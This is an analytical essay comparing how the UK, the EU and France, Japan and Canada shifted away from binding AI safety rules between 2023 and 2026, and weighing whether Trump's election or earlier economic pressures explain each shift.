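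So a pivot was already visible two months before the American election, and none of the people Coulter quoted mentioned Trump. But the pivot was in emphasis and money, and ministers had not given up on the bill, though it was late.

### The promise outlived Trump's victory

Ministers kept promising the bill after the November election, so the result did not immediately frighten them off. The day after the vote, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that a law would come within the next year, according to the newspaper's report, quoted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. The law would make the companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body with "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens". Two weeks later, a minister repeated the commitment to "new, binding requirements"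 in a House of Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

Kyle did not plan a severe law. In December, Hersey (2024) reported in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* that Kyle had told lawmakers this, and that he wanted to avoid "over-regulation". Companies already keeping their voluntary promises would have had little more to do, but they would no longer have been free to stop.

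The UK government published Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office. Much of its argument is about Britain being left behind. In the foreword, Kyle warned of falling behind the United States and China. Clifford wrote that the country should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with national champions at the frontier of AI. He thought Britain could hardly reach the government's target of the highest sustained growth in the G7 without the technology. He recommended expanding public computing for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030 and creating "AI Growth Zones", where data centers would get planning approval and electricity sooner. He judged the risks of investing and preparing too little to be "much greater than the risks from the opposite".

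*Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) says that the plan "made little mention of AI safety". Safety does take up little of the plan, but Clifford recommended that the government "support and grow" the safety institute, and he thought it essential that the government quickly settle how it would regulate frontier models. Ministers agreed. In the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), they again promised to consult on a law and to make the institute a statutory body, with spring 2025 as the delivery date. They also announced a new supercomputer, after shelving a different one the previous August.

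Trump cannot have caused this plan. Starmer wrote in his foreword to the response that he had commissioned the plan "within days of our election", meaning Labour's. The pressure for growth also reached regulators with no special responsibility for frontier AI. That January, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the government changed the leadership of the Competition and Markets Authority because it found the regulator's plans to promote growth insufficient.

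### Paris and Munich

In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration. Mando Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, sees this as the moment when Britain's alignment with American priorities became clear. The government's official objection was that the declaration contained too little about national security. That explanation is at least consistent with its next step, renaming its institute to emphasise national security.

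Britain's refusal to sign is poor evidence of its motive, because a defender of the Bletchley agenda might also have rejected such a weak text. Britain gave up nothing on safety by not signing, and it avoided siding against Washington.

Kyle announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the interior ministry on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

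In the same press release, the government announced an agreement with the American developer Anthropic to explore how its Claude models could improve public services. Ministers wanted more such agreements with leading AI companies. They were therefore seeking partnerships with the companies whose models the institute examines and whose voluntary promises the delayed bill was supposed to make binding.

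### Did the institute's work change?

Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer writing in November 2025, thinks that the British and American institutes "now focus only on security risks" and that Britain has been helping to erase the vocabulary of AI safety. The British institute removed phrases such as "societal impacts" and "unequal outcomes" from its public materials. Britain and the United States also proposed renaming the international network of safety institutes, but the network rejected the proposal at the time.

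The institute's mandate supports Kyle more than Rachovitsa allows. Rachovitsa defines AI security as protecting AI systems from outside attackers, and safety as covering the full range of risks, intended or not. But in his letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, Kyle (2025) said the institute would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. He added that danger might also come "from the models themselves" if people failed to keep them in check. Testing for that danger is safety work by Rachovitsa's definition, and governments had a similar worry at Bletchley.

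Some of the change in vocabulary also came before Munich. Clifford was already using "societal resilience" for part of the institute's research in January, though Rachovitsa treats the phrase as an obscure substitute for "societal impacts".

Kyle's reply was not completely accurate. He told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). But the institute's earlier tests, as Rachovitsa describes them, covered the effects of AI on society as well as weapons and hacking, and the new remit left less room for studying those social effects. If the institute had never done much work on bias, there was also no practical need to announce that it would not do any. Kyle's stated reason for the change was that it matched what the public expected of such a body. The announcement would also have been welcome in Washington,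 where some Republicans regarded this sort of research as left-wing politics, but no document shows that Kyle had them in mind.

The institute's actions after the renaming are more telling than its vocabulary. It helped to lead the international network's second and third joint testing exercises, while the United States stayed out of both. A government that was simply copying Washington would not have kept up the joint tests. Kyle also instructed the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", the month after DeepSeek released R1.

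Kyle gave no figures for staff or budget in February. Sunak's government had given the institute £100 million, far more than its American and European counterparts received. In January 2025 ministers said they would confirm its future funding in later spending reviews, so when Kyle promised continuity he could not yet show that the money would last. The best later evidence comes from a critic, Rachovitsa, who nine months after the renaming still called it the only well-resourced institute of its kind and said it had the largest team in the world working on the science of AI safety. That makes a drastic cut unlikely, though a smaller one is possible.

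Kyle was mostly right about the institute, but he had also promised to put it on a statutory footing, which depended on a bill.

### Why the bill never came

On 24 February 2025, the day Kyle wrote to Onwurah, The Guardian reported in the headline of *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025) that ministers were seeking "to align with Trump administration". A Labour source told the newspaper that the government was reluctant to do anything that might make Britain less attractive to AI firms. The bill would not appear before the summer. According to Computing's *IT Essentials*, a source inside the party described it as "properly in the background".

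Six weeks earlier, the government was still promising action by the spring. In between, Trump took office, DeepSeek's model shook the markets, and Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" in a speech in Paris. The timing fits the Guardian's headline well, but it also fits alarm about Chinese competition, which the sources did not give as a reason.

These accounts may be unreliable, because people in Labour who wanted the bill had an interest in embarrassing ministers by tying the delay to Trump. Onwurah, who spoke on the record, had a suspicion but no proof. Her committee had asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the lack of a bill was a response to criticism of Europe's approach from Vance and Elon Musk. In a reply quoted by Jackson, the department did not mention the United States. It said it was still refining proposals that would "incentivise innovation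 and investment" and would consult "in due course".

The Guardian's sources also gave two motives. The first, pleasing Trump, is US transmission. The second, keeping Britain attractive to AI companies, is structural pressure that existed before he won. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests fear of losing foreign investment, particularly American, as one possible reason Labour did not commit to a bill in its first legislative program. Kyle said he was dealing with "companies which are outspending our entire British state" on innovation, and that the government should show some humility and treat them with the statecraft it normally reserved for other countries. Computing, citing The Times, reports that he held a striking number of meetings with big technology firms, including Amazon, Google and Meta.

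The motives are hard to separate because a country's appeal to investors depends on how it compares with others. Once an American government opposed AI rules, the same mild British law would make Britain look stricter, and ministers could worry about that even if no one threatened them. A law that asked for no more than the voluntary code would have imposed little direct cost, so the ministers who delayed it were probably more worried about the signal it would send, which Trump's victory made more awkward.

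The government also faced a domestic complication over copyright. On 7 June The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more 'comprehensive' bill* (2025) reported a further delay because ministers wanted one law to cover both safety and copyright. Clifford had called for looser rules on the use of protected works in AI training, to match the EU's, and the government was still deciding what to do. Copyright may have been a real reason to wait or just an excuse, but tying a modest safety law to an unsettled dispute between AI developers and the creative industries made it unlikely to pass quickly.

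Kyle later left the technology department, and 2025 ended without a bill. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include one either, as Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) notes.

Trump's election probably helped to stall the bill in early 2025, judging by the timing and by accounts from people inside Labour. But Britain might not have had a law even if he had lost. Between July and November 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, ministers did not open the consultation they had promised "shortly". Most likely, the bill was already a low priority and became awkward after Trump won. It is unclear why the government pulled it from the King's Speech in July 2024. If ministers already feared losing investment then, the motive described by the Guardian's source predated Trump's victory by more than three months.

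## Did France and the European Commission turn before Trump's election?

France turned against regulating the most capable AI models in November 2023, a year before Donald Trump won his second term, so his victory cannot explain that change. The European Commission's timing is less clear. European leaders began a campaign to cut regulation before the American election, but the Commission did not drop a proposed AI law until three weeks after Trump took office, and it did not propose delaying parts of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, until November 2025. France and the Commission also turned against different rules, so the two changes may have had different causes.

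### France's reversal

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses, impose duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and impose few or no duties on most others. General-purpose systems did not fit this scheme well because they have no single use. Slovenia, which then chaired the negotiations among member states, drafted a provision that kept such systems outside the Act unless someone put them to a regulated use.

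France took over the presidency of the Council of the EU in January 2022 and replaced that provision. Its text of 13 May, the Council's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), proposed duties for any general-purpose system that people might use for high-risk purposes, including pre-trained models and open-source software. Developers would have to manage risks and the quality of their training data, meet accuracy and security standards, and keep technical documents for ten years. They could avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in good faith, and small and medium-sized companies were exempt. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), a summary from the same day, notes that France applied only some of the Act's obligations to these systems.

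Eighteen months later France took nearly the opposite position. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), Italy, France and Germany argued that the risks come from how people apply AI and not from the technology itself. They still accepted rules for general-purpose systems, but wanted "mandatory self-regulation" for the "foundation models" underneath them. Each developer would have to publish a model card describing its model's capabilities, limits and results in security tests. A new body could check the cards, but there would be no sanctions at first, and governments would consider imposing them only if developers repeatedly broke the code of conduct. The three also rejected a "two-tier approach", in which some models would carry heavier duties than others.

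*Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) illustrated the distinction with OpenAI's products. Under the joint position, the Act would cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model that powered it. France's 2022 text could have covered both, since it applied to pre-trained models. France did therefore reverse itself on this point, but the reversal may look sharper than it was. A country chairing negotiations drafts what other governments might accept, so the 2022 text does not show exactly what France itself wanted.

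All three governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration earlier the same month. When they changed course, the United States had just taken meaningful steps toward regulating AI, as a lawyer quoted by Meyer pointed out, so they were not following Washington. Emmanuel Macron was a centrist, Olaf Scholz led a center-left coalition in Germany, and Giorgia Meloni led a right-wing one in Italy. Their joint paper is only one piece of evidence, but it is hard to see how party ideology could have produced it.

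### Mistral, Cédric O and the Paris summit

Between France's two positions, OpenAI released ChatGPT and a French company, Mistral AI, formed in the hope of competing with it. Mistral started work in the spring of 2023 and raised €105 million in June. Cédric O, one of its co-founders, had advised Macron on the digital economy from 2017 and then served as his digital minister until May 2022. At a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the chair of the inquiry noted that O held his Mistral shares through a consulting company and advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024.

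Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023, with O in charge of EU relations. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* credits him with a "key role" in turning the French government against rules for foundation models. Kraus reports his public warning that the Act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much. Germany had a similar company, Aleph Alpha, backed by the industrial firms SAP and Bosch. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, its founder met the whole German cabinet at a retreat in August 2023. Officials from the three countries met technology companies in October to discuss industrial cooperation. Afterwards Robert Habeck, the German economy minister and a Green, called for "innovation-friendly regulation" of general-purpose AI.

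This shows that O had a motive and access to Macron, and the order of events fits, but it does not show that he changed Macron's mind. Macron had supported French start-ups since 2017 and might have protected Mistral without prompting. France's interests had also changed, because it now had a developer that the rules under discussion in late 2023 would affect. Those rules depended on the model, not the company's size, whereas the exemption for small companies in France's 2022 text would probably have covered Mistral in its first year.

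O testified under oath in May 2026. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, suggested that his position had shifted between his time in government and his time at Mistral. He replied that it had not changed at all, and that the provisions he disliked had only entered the negotiations in September 2023. He said the Commission hurriedly decided to regulate large models after an open letter, which he attributed to Elon Musk, warned of systemic risks from AI. He thought this was a mistake because the law should regulate how a technology is used, as it bans hitting people with hammers but doesn't regulate hammers themselves.

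He was defending his own conduct, but the documents partly support him. The French text of 2022 tied its duties to high-risk uses, while the later proposals applied to powerful models regardless of their use. But the 2022 text also covered pre-trained models, and France circulated it while he was still the minister responsible for digital policy.

France had turned by the end of 2023, but neither it nor Mistral got everything it wanted from the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory judged the three governments "largely successful" in the final negotiations that December, yet the finished Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models and heavier ones on developers of the most powerful models. The joint paper had opposed this two-tier approach.

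The Paris summit of February 2025 is weaker evidence of an early turn. France was already planning the summit before the American election and used it to attract money. According to Chatelain, it mobilized hundreds of billions of euros of investment in data centers, and pledges on that scale take time to arrange. France therefore probably intended a summit about investment whoever won the election. But governments settled the closing statement after Trump took office, and the early planning does not show whether France always meant to leave out severe risks or did so to win American support. France's position in 2023 makes the first explanation more plausible.

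### The Commission's campaign to cut regulation

In spring 2024 Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, published a report on the single market. That September Mario Draghi, also a former Italian prime minister and a former head of the European Central Bank, published one for the Commission on why Europe's economy was falling behind. According to AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable*, both argued that regulation was eroding Europe's position in the global technology race. Letta came from the center-left, so the criticism was not confined to the right.

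The Council of the EU's statement *Artificial Intelligence* traces the recent changes to the AI Act back to these two reports. In October 2024 the leaders of the member states asked every EU institution to act on the reports as a priority. On 8 November, in the Budapest declaration, the leaders called for a "simplification revolution" that would drastically reduce the burden of rules and reporting on businesses. Although this was three days after the American election, Trump is unlikely to have been the reason, because the leaders were following up their own request from October.

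The Commission turned these demands into a program called the Competitiveness Compass, which it published on 29 January 2025, nine days after Trump's inauguration. In February it began proposing "omnibus" laws, each amending several existing laws at once, starting with sustainability reporting. By mid-2026 it had proposed ten, covering AI, farming, chemicals, defense, cars, and food and animal feed safety, among other subjects. If the Commission had mainly wanted to placate Washington over technology, it would have had little reason to start with sustainability reporting or to simplify farm rules.

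Draghi's report and the leaders' request show that the general pressure to deregulate came before Trump's victory, but not that the Commission had already decided to weaken its AI rules. Ursula von der Leyen, its president since 2019, was still defending the AI Act at the Paris summit, where she called it a single set of safety rules replacing 27 national ones. "Safety is in the interest of business," she said, before promising to cut red tape. Finding out what moved the Commission on AI requires looking at what it did to particular laws.

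### Why did the Commission drop the AI Liability Directive?

Someone who sues over harm from an AI system normally has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. This can be very difficult when neither side can explain how the system reached its output. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have let national courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Courts could also have presumed, in some circumstances, that the defendant's fault caused the harm unless the defendant showed otherwise. The AI Act was supposed to prevent harm, and the directive would have made it easier for victims to get compensation when harm still occurred.

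The Commission listed the directive for withdrawal in its 2025 work program, adopted on 11 February. Its official reason was "no foreseeable agreement". A week later Ioana Mazilescu, an official in the Commission's justice department, told a parliamentary committee that the main problem was how difficult the proposal was.

There is good evidence that resistance to the AI liability directive predated Trump's second term. Sasdelli, in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, describes a general lack of interest among governments from the beginning, with diplomats openly indifferent. Some people doubted that the directive was necessary, because the EU was already extending its law on defective products to cover software. According to Kraus, France had questioned the directive well before Trump's election.

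But the governments' indifference does not explain why the Commission gave up on the proposal when it did. The governments were no keener in July 2024, when the Commission sent them and the European Parliament an updated draft that increased the responsibility of companies deploying AI. Seven months later, the Commission announced that it could foresee no agreement, although Parliament had not yet reached a position. Parliament's internal market committee published its opinion nearly two weeks after that announcement, on 24 February.

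In those seven months, Draghi had published his report, the member states' leaders had demanded simplification, and von der Leyen had begun a second term with a new team of commissioners, who were reviewing unfinished proposals from her first. Trump had also returned to office. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the Commission presented its whole work program as a way to cut administrative burdens and encourage growth, which fits the agenda that Draghi and the leaders had set.

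The timing has also drawn attention because JD Vance gave his Paris speech on the day the Commission adopted the program. The speech cannot have been the cause, since officials must have drafted the program before he spoke. Earlier American pressure may have played a part, since Trump had complained in January that European fines on Apple, Google and Meta were "a form of taxation". But the German lawmaker Axel Voss, the directive's best-known defender, thought the cause was "likely" pressure from industry lobbyists, and said that the Commission had caved in to large technology companies. He was angry and was making an inference, but he did not blame Washington, even though he had no reason to spare the Commission the more embarrassing charge of obeying a foreign government.

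The new Commission, under orders to simplify, most likely looked for proposals to abandon and chose one that few governments would object to losing. Trump's return may have made the choice easier, but the decision can be explained without it.

The withdrawal also did less harm than some of its critics suggested. *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025), by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, warned that the withdrawal left a "gaping hole" in European law. But CEPS also thought the directive was overly cautious and had overlooked generative AI. Peter Craddock, a lawyer interviewed by IAPP, said victims could still sue under national laws, which do not usually lead to massively different outcomes.

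### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission's larger retreat came on 19 November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that included amendments to the AI Act. Sweden's prime minister had already publicly called for a pause in applying the Act. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal on the amendments in May 2026, which Parliament approved on 16 June and the governments on 29 June. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the new law entered into force on 27 July. That was six days before the duties for high-risk AI systems would otherwise have begun. The rest of the package, on data and privacy, was still going through the legislature that month.

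| Duty under the AI Act | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on eight harmful practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers who break those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for sorting CVs | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
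| Duties on high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National "sandboxes" where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the delays on the grounds that technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that were supposed to check compliance. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission had asked Europe's standards organizations in May 2023 to finish the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026. Companies would have had to meet detailed duties without the documents meant to tell them how,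 which would have been a problem whoever governed in Washington or Brussels.

Late standards cannot account for the whole law, because some of the changes are permanent. Companies no longer have to "ensure" that their staff understand AI well enough, but only to take measures to support this. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so fewer systems count as high-risk. They also moved machinery from the Act's direct reach into separate legislation and extended some of the relief for small businesses to somewhat larger ones. These changes follow from the wish to reduce burdens on business, which the Commission and the member states' leaders had been expressing openly since 2024.

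Commentators disagree about how much the omnibus weakened the Act. The law firm DLA Piper points out that lawmakers neither suspended the Act nor abandoned its risk-based structure. Raposo (2026), who believes that Europe overregulates AI, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and merely buy time. That seems too dismissive, at least for the next few years, because a person whom an automated system wrongly rejects for a job in 2027 will have fewer protections than the original Act promised. O regretted the delay, even though his new company makes educational AI for families and would benefit from it. He told the French inquiry that such rules should apply when companies give children AI tools.

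### A Parliament further to the right

A turn that began before November 2024 could still have had a partisan cause, because European voters moved the European Parliament to the right in June 2024. The parties differed on AI. Anne Goldmann and Kristina Weissenbach read the manifestos of the main European parties and of national parties in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland, and interviewed members of the Parliament. According to *New Issue, Old Topics?* (2025), a summary from CAIS, the German research institute where Goldmann works, left-leaning parties concentrated on regulation and AI's effects on society, while right-leaning parties emphasized economic opportunity.

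Members then divided roughly as these manifestos would suggest. In the internal market committee, the center-right European People's Party (EPP), the liberal Renew group and the hard-right Patriots rejected the liability directive, while the Social Democrat Brando Benifei called its withdrawal a setback. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* records that EPP and Renew members led Parliament's negotiations on the AI part of the omnibus. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that Greens accused the EPP of allying with the right during those talks. A Parliament with more Greens and Social Democrats would probably have fought harder for the original dates and against the exemption for machinery.

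It is less clear that such a Parliament would have prevented the retreat. Goldmann and Weissenbach found that AI was not a prominent issue in the campaign, and that parties broadly agreed on principles such as transparency and human oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records 423 votes for the final omnibus, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The abstentions, more than a quarter of the total, suggest considerable unease, but few members were willing to oppose the law outright. Voss, who fought hardest for the liability directive, belongs to the EPP.

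The change in Parliament also cannot explain what the other institutions did before it. France, Germany and Italy wrote their joint paper seven months before the parliamentary election. Von der Leyen, of the EPP, led the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act and when it proposed to delay it. Germany asked for lighter rules under governments led by different parties. A Green economy minister did so in 2023, and the Christian Democratic chancellor Friedrich Merz later supported easing the rules for industrial AI during the omnibus talks. The two men wanted relief from different rules, but both governments had to consider German industry.

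### The duties on general-purpose models

The AI Act rules closest to the concerns of the Bletchley summit took effect on schedule. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they built them and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most powerful models must also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. It could have delayed these rules with the same excuse it used for high-risk systems, because general-purpose models have no official standards either. As of October 2026 it had not asked for any, and it pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. The lack of standards therefore made a delay easier to justify but did not force one.

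These duties fall heavily on American companies, and Trump's administration had lobbied against the Act. If the Commission had mainly wanted to please Washington, these duties would have been the obvious ones to postpone. Instead, it delayed rules on uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which also burden many European businesses.

That is almost the reverse of what France wanted in 2023, when it accepted regulation of how people use AI but opposed binding rules for the models themselves. France clearly turned before Trump's victory, but this does not show that the Commission had begun to turn on the same issue. The Commission kept the binding rules for frontier models, the issue on which France had given way to its national champion.

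## Why did Japan and Canada turn with no change of ruling party?

Japan's conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and Canada's center-left Liberal Party each held the prime minister's office before and after their governments turned toward growth, so a change of governing party cannot have caused either turn. But both countries changed prime ministers, and both announced their main decisions after Donald Trump's election, so new leaders or American influence could still explain the turns. The two countries also gave up different things. Japan dropped an idea it had never adopted, while Canada's government chose not to bring back a bill of its own.

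### Japan considers binding rules

In early 2024 Japan seemed to be heading toward a law on frontier AI. The LDP had a project team on AI, led by the lawmaker Masaki Taira, and that February some of its members submitted a draft law as a private proposal. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft* (2024) summarizes it. Developers of the largest models would have had to take seven measures, including internal and external safety tests, protection of unpublished models against theft, and disclosure of what a model could and could not do. Industry would have set the detailed standards. Developers would have had to report regularly to the government, and could have faced fines or criminal penalties if they broke the reporting duties or disobeyed orders.

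The same month, Reuters' *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports* said the LDP would ask the government for a law within the year, with penalties for developers such as OpenAI.

The government was more cautious. In May 2024 its AI strategy team published *「AI制度に関する考え方」について*, a Cabinet Office paper on how to approach AI rules. The team noted that Japan, unlike the EU and the United States, had no binding rules aimed at large or high-risk models. It rejected the idea that guardrails and innovation are opposed. But it wanted Japan to rely on non-binding guidelines as far as possible, and proposed only to consider whether a law was also needed for developers of the most powerful models.

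Both documents drew heavily on foreign examples. The seven measures in the LDP draft matched promises that large AI companies had made to Joe Biden's White House in 2023. The Cabinet Office team pointed out that the United States and the European Union both imposed duties on developers of large models, and argued that Japan's rules should be consistent with those abroad. The same argument would support weaker rules in Japan if the United States weakened its own.

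### The AI Promotion Act

In July 2024 Japan's Cabinet Office set up a study group of experts to consider what the country should do about AI. The group published a draft of its interim report on 27 December and the final version on 4 February 2025. Hiroki Habuka describes the report in *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS. The group preferred existing sector laws and voluntary measures by businesses to broad new rules for AI. It recommended a law that would create a central body for AI policy and let the government collect information about serious incidents, without legal sanctions.

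Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect a week later. It is a "fundamental law", meaning it sets principles and gives the government tasks but leaves detailed rules for later. The prime minister chairs a new AI Strategy Headquarters, which includes every other minister, and the government must write a national AI plan. The government can also investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and advise the businesses involved.

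The Act places few demands on companies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, their only direct obligation is to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures, a common phrase in Japanese law that is not enforceable. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* interprets the duties a little more broadly, but also says the Act sets no penalties for breaching them. One of these duties is to make reasonable efforts to use AI to become more efficient, so the law encourages businesses to adopt AI more clearly than it restrains them.

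| | LDP members' draft, February 2024 | AI Promotion Act, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses with duties | Developers of the largest models | Any business that develops, provides or uses AI |
| Safety tests | Compulsory in high-risk areas | Not required |
| Reports to the government | Regular and compulsory | A duty to try to cooperate with requests |
| Penalties | Fines or criminal penalties for breaking reporting duties or orders | None |

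Supporters of this approach expected companies to cooperate to protect their reputations. Japanese news outlets reported that the government would probably be able to name serious offenders publicly, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks this could be a powerful deterrent in Japanese business culture. The evidence so far is mixed at best. In November 2026 a government working group acknowledged, without naming them, that some businesses had refused to cooperate with official inquiries under the Act, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026).

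### Did Japan really change course?

Habuka calls the interim report a "marked departure" from the proposals of early 2024. But the law firm White & Case thinks the Act is "not a major shift", because Japan had long relied on guidelines. Japan's record before 2024 supports White & Case's view. A CSIS timeline (2025) lists non-binding documents from social principles for AI in 2019 to guidelines for business in April 2024, which the government updated in March 2025.

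The disagreement is partly about which baseline to use. The Act is a large retreat from the LDP draft, since it dropped the compulsory tests, reports and penalties, but it removed no rule already in force and gave Japan a new statute. Habuka's account also overstates how firm the baseline was. He writes that both documents of early 2024 recommended new regulation of large models, but the Cabinet Office had only asked whether to regulate them, and the LDP draft was a private proposal.

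Taira himself said Japan's position had not changed. In early 2025, by then digital minister, he addressed the study group as it considered public comments on its draft. According to minutes published by Japan's Cabinet Office, he said that Japan had always aimed to be the most AI-friendly country in the world, by minimizing risks and maximizing benefits, and that this stance was unwavering. Ministers have an interest in sounding consistent, but the LDP was already using the "AI-friendly" slogan in 2024, while members of his own team were proposing criminal penalties, so he may not have seen a conflict between the slogan and the penalties.

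Japan did turn, but less than Habuka suggests. It seriously considered binding rules for frontier developers, then decided against them. It kept its guidelines and its AI safety institute but lost the prospect of enforcement.

### What changed Japan's mind?

Habuka gives several reasons for the more cautious report. The risks of AI are complex, nobody can yet assess the safety of advanced models very well, and Trump had set an "early precedent" by repealing Biden's executive order on AI. The LDP had also lost its majority in the October 2024 general election, which made ambitious legislation difficult.

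The dates do not support the claim about the repeal. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, but the study group's draft had been open for public comment since 27 December (Japan's Cabinet Office, *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果*, 2025). By Habuka's own account, the group had already rejected regulating only large models. The decision against penalties was also public before Trump was sworn in. A report dated 20 January in Tokyo, fourteen hours ahead of Washington, said that the planned bill would name bad operators but not punish them (Jiji, *日本:国会提出予定のAI法案、人権侵害などに関わったAI事業者名を公表できるようにする方針*, 2025).

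Trump's election in November is a more plausible influence than his repeal of the order. He had promised the repeal during his campaign, so Japanese officials could see by mid-November that one of their two foreign models for binding rules was about to disappear. The other had also looked less secure since September, when Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness appeared. The study group had been meeting since July, and records of its members' views before November would help to separate these influences. Those views are difficult to establish because the group held its discussions in private, which Habuka criticized.

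The same dates rule out DeepSeek's R1 model as the cause. R1 appeared in January, after the draft was out, and Habuka found that it had little impact on the final version. Many Japanese technology companies welcomed the model and began adapting it for their own products. If competition with China affected the report, it did so through worries that existed before R1.

The Japanese government's loss of its majority is a political cause, but not the one the partisan explanation describes, because the same party stayed in power with fewer seats. A minority government might avoid a contentious bill whatever it thought of the contents. But this one did pass the AI Promotion Act, and nobody has shown that opposition parties would have blocked a stricter law.

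The government gave mostly economic reasons. In a summary of the Act, the Cabinet Office said Japan ranked only twelfth in the world for private investment in AI. The AI Basic Plan, which the government approved on 23 December 2025, describes Japan as slow to invest in AI and to use it. The government hoped that AI would help with a shrinking population, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages. These problems are much older than Trump's victory and also predate the proposals of early 2024, so they explain why Japan wanted more AI better than they explain why it decided against binding rules when it did.

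White & Case reports that Japan's draft AI budget for 2026 was 502.7 billion yen. About 90 percent was for strengthening the country's ability to develop AI, including more than 387 billion yen for a model to run robots and other machines. The category for AI governance received 1.1 billion yen, or about 0.2 percent. That comparison exaggerates the neglect of safety, because writing guidelines and testing models cost far less than training models. Still, the budget fits the priorities of the Act. Three LDP prime ministers held office over this period. Fumio Kishida governed at the time of the early 2024 proposals, Shigeru Ishiba when the Act passed, and Sanae Takaichi when the government approved the plan.

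### How Canada lost its AI bill

Canada's government had gone further than Japan's by putting a binding law before Parliament. Justin Trudeau's Liberals introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. Most of the bill dealt with privacy, but its last part, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have been the country's first AI law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results, or face fines. The bill left much of the detail, including what counted as high-impact, to later regulations.

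The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced that he would resign once the Liberals had chosen a new leader. At his request, the governor general prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and with it all government bills that had not passed, including C-27. This happened because of a crisis over Trudeau's leadership, two weeks before Trump took office. It had nothing to do with AI, so it is not evidence that Canada had turned against regulation.

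The bill's slow progress before then is slightly better evidence. A government that considered an AI law urgent would probably have passed one in two and a half years, although C-27 also had plenty of critics, some of whom thought ministers had listened too much to industry. BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* cites an analysis of public records by Andrew Clement, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. He found that the Trudeau government had consulted 216 businesses and industry groups on the bill, but only 28 academic organizations and nine civil society groups. Companies therefore had good access to ministers well before the change of prime minister.

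### The choice not to revive it

Mark Carney, a former central banker, succeeded Trudeau in March 2025 and won the general election in April. He appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence. In his first speech in the job, on 10 June, Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*. He compared AI to a bucking bronco and said regulation should make sure "the horse doesn't kick people in the face" rather than try to saddle it, which would be hard. This meant starting with privacy and data protection.

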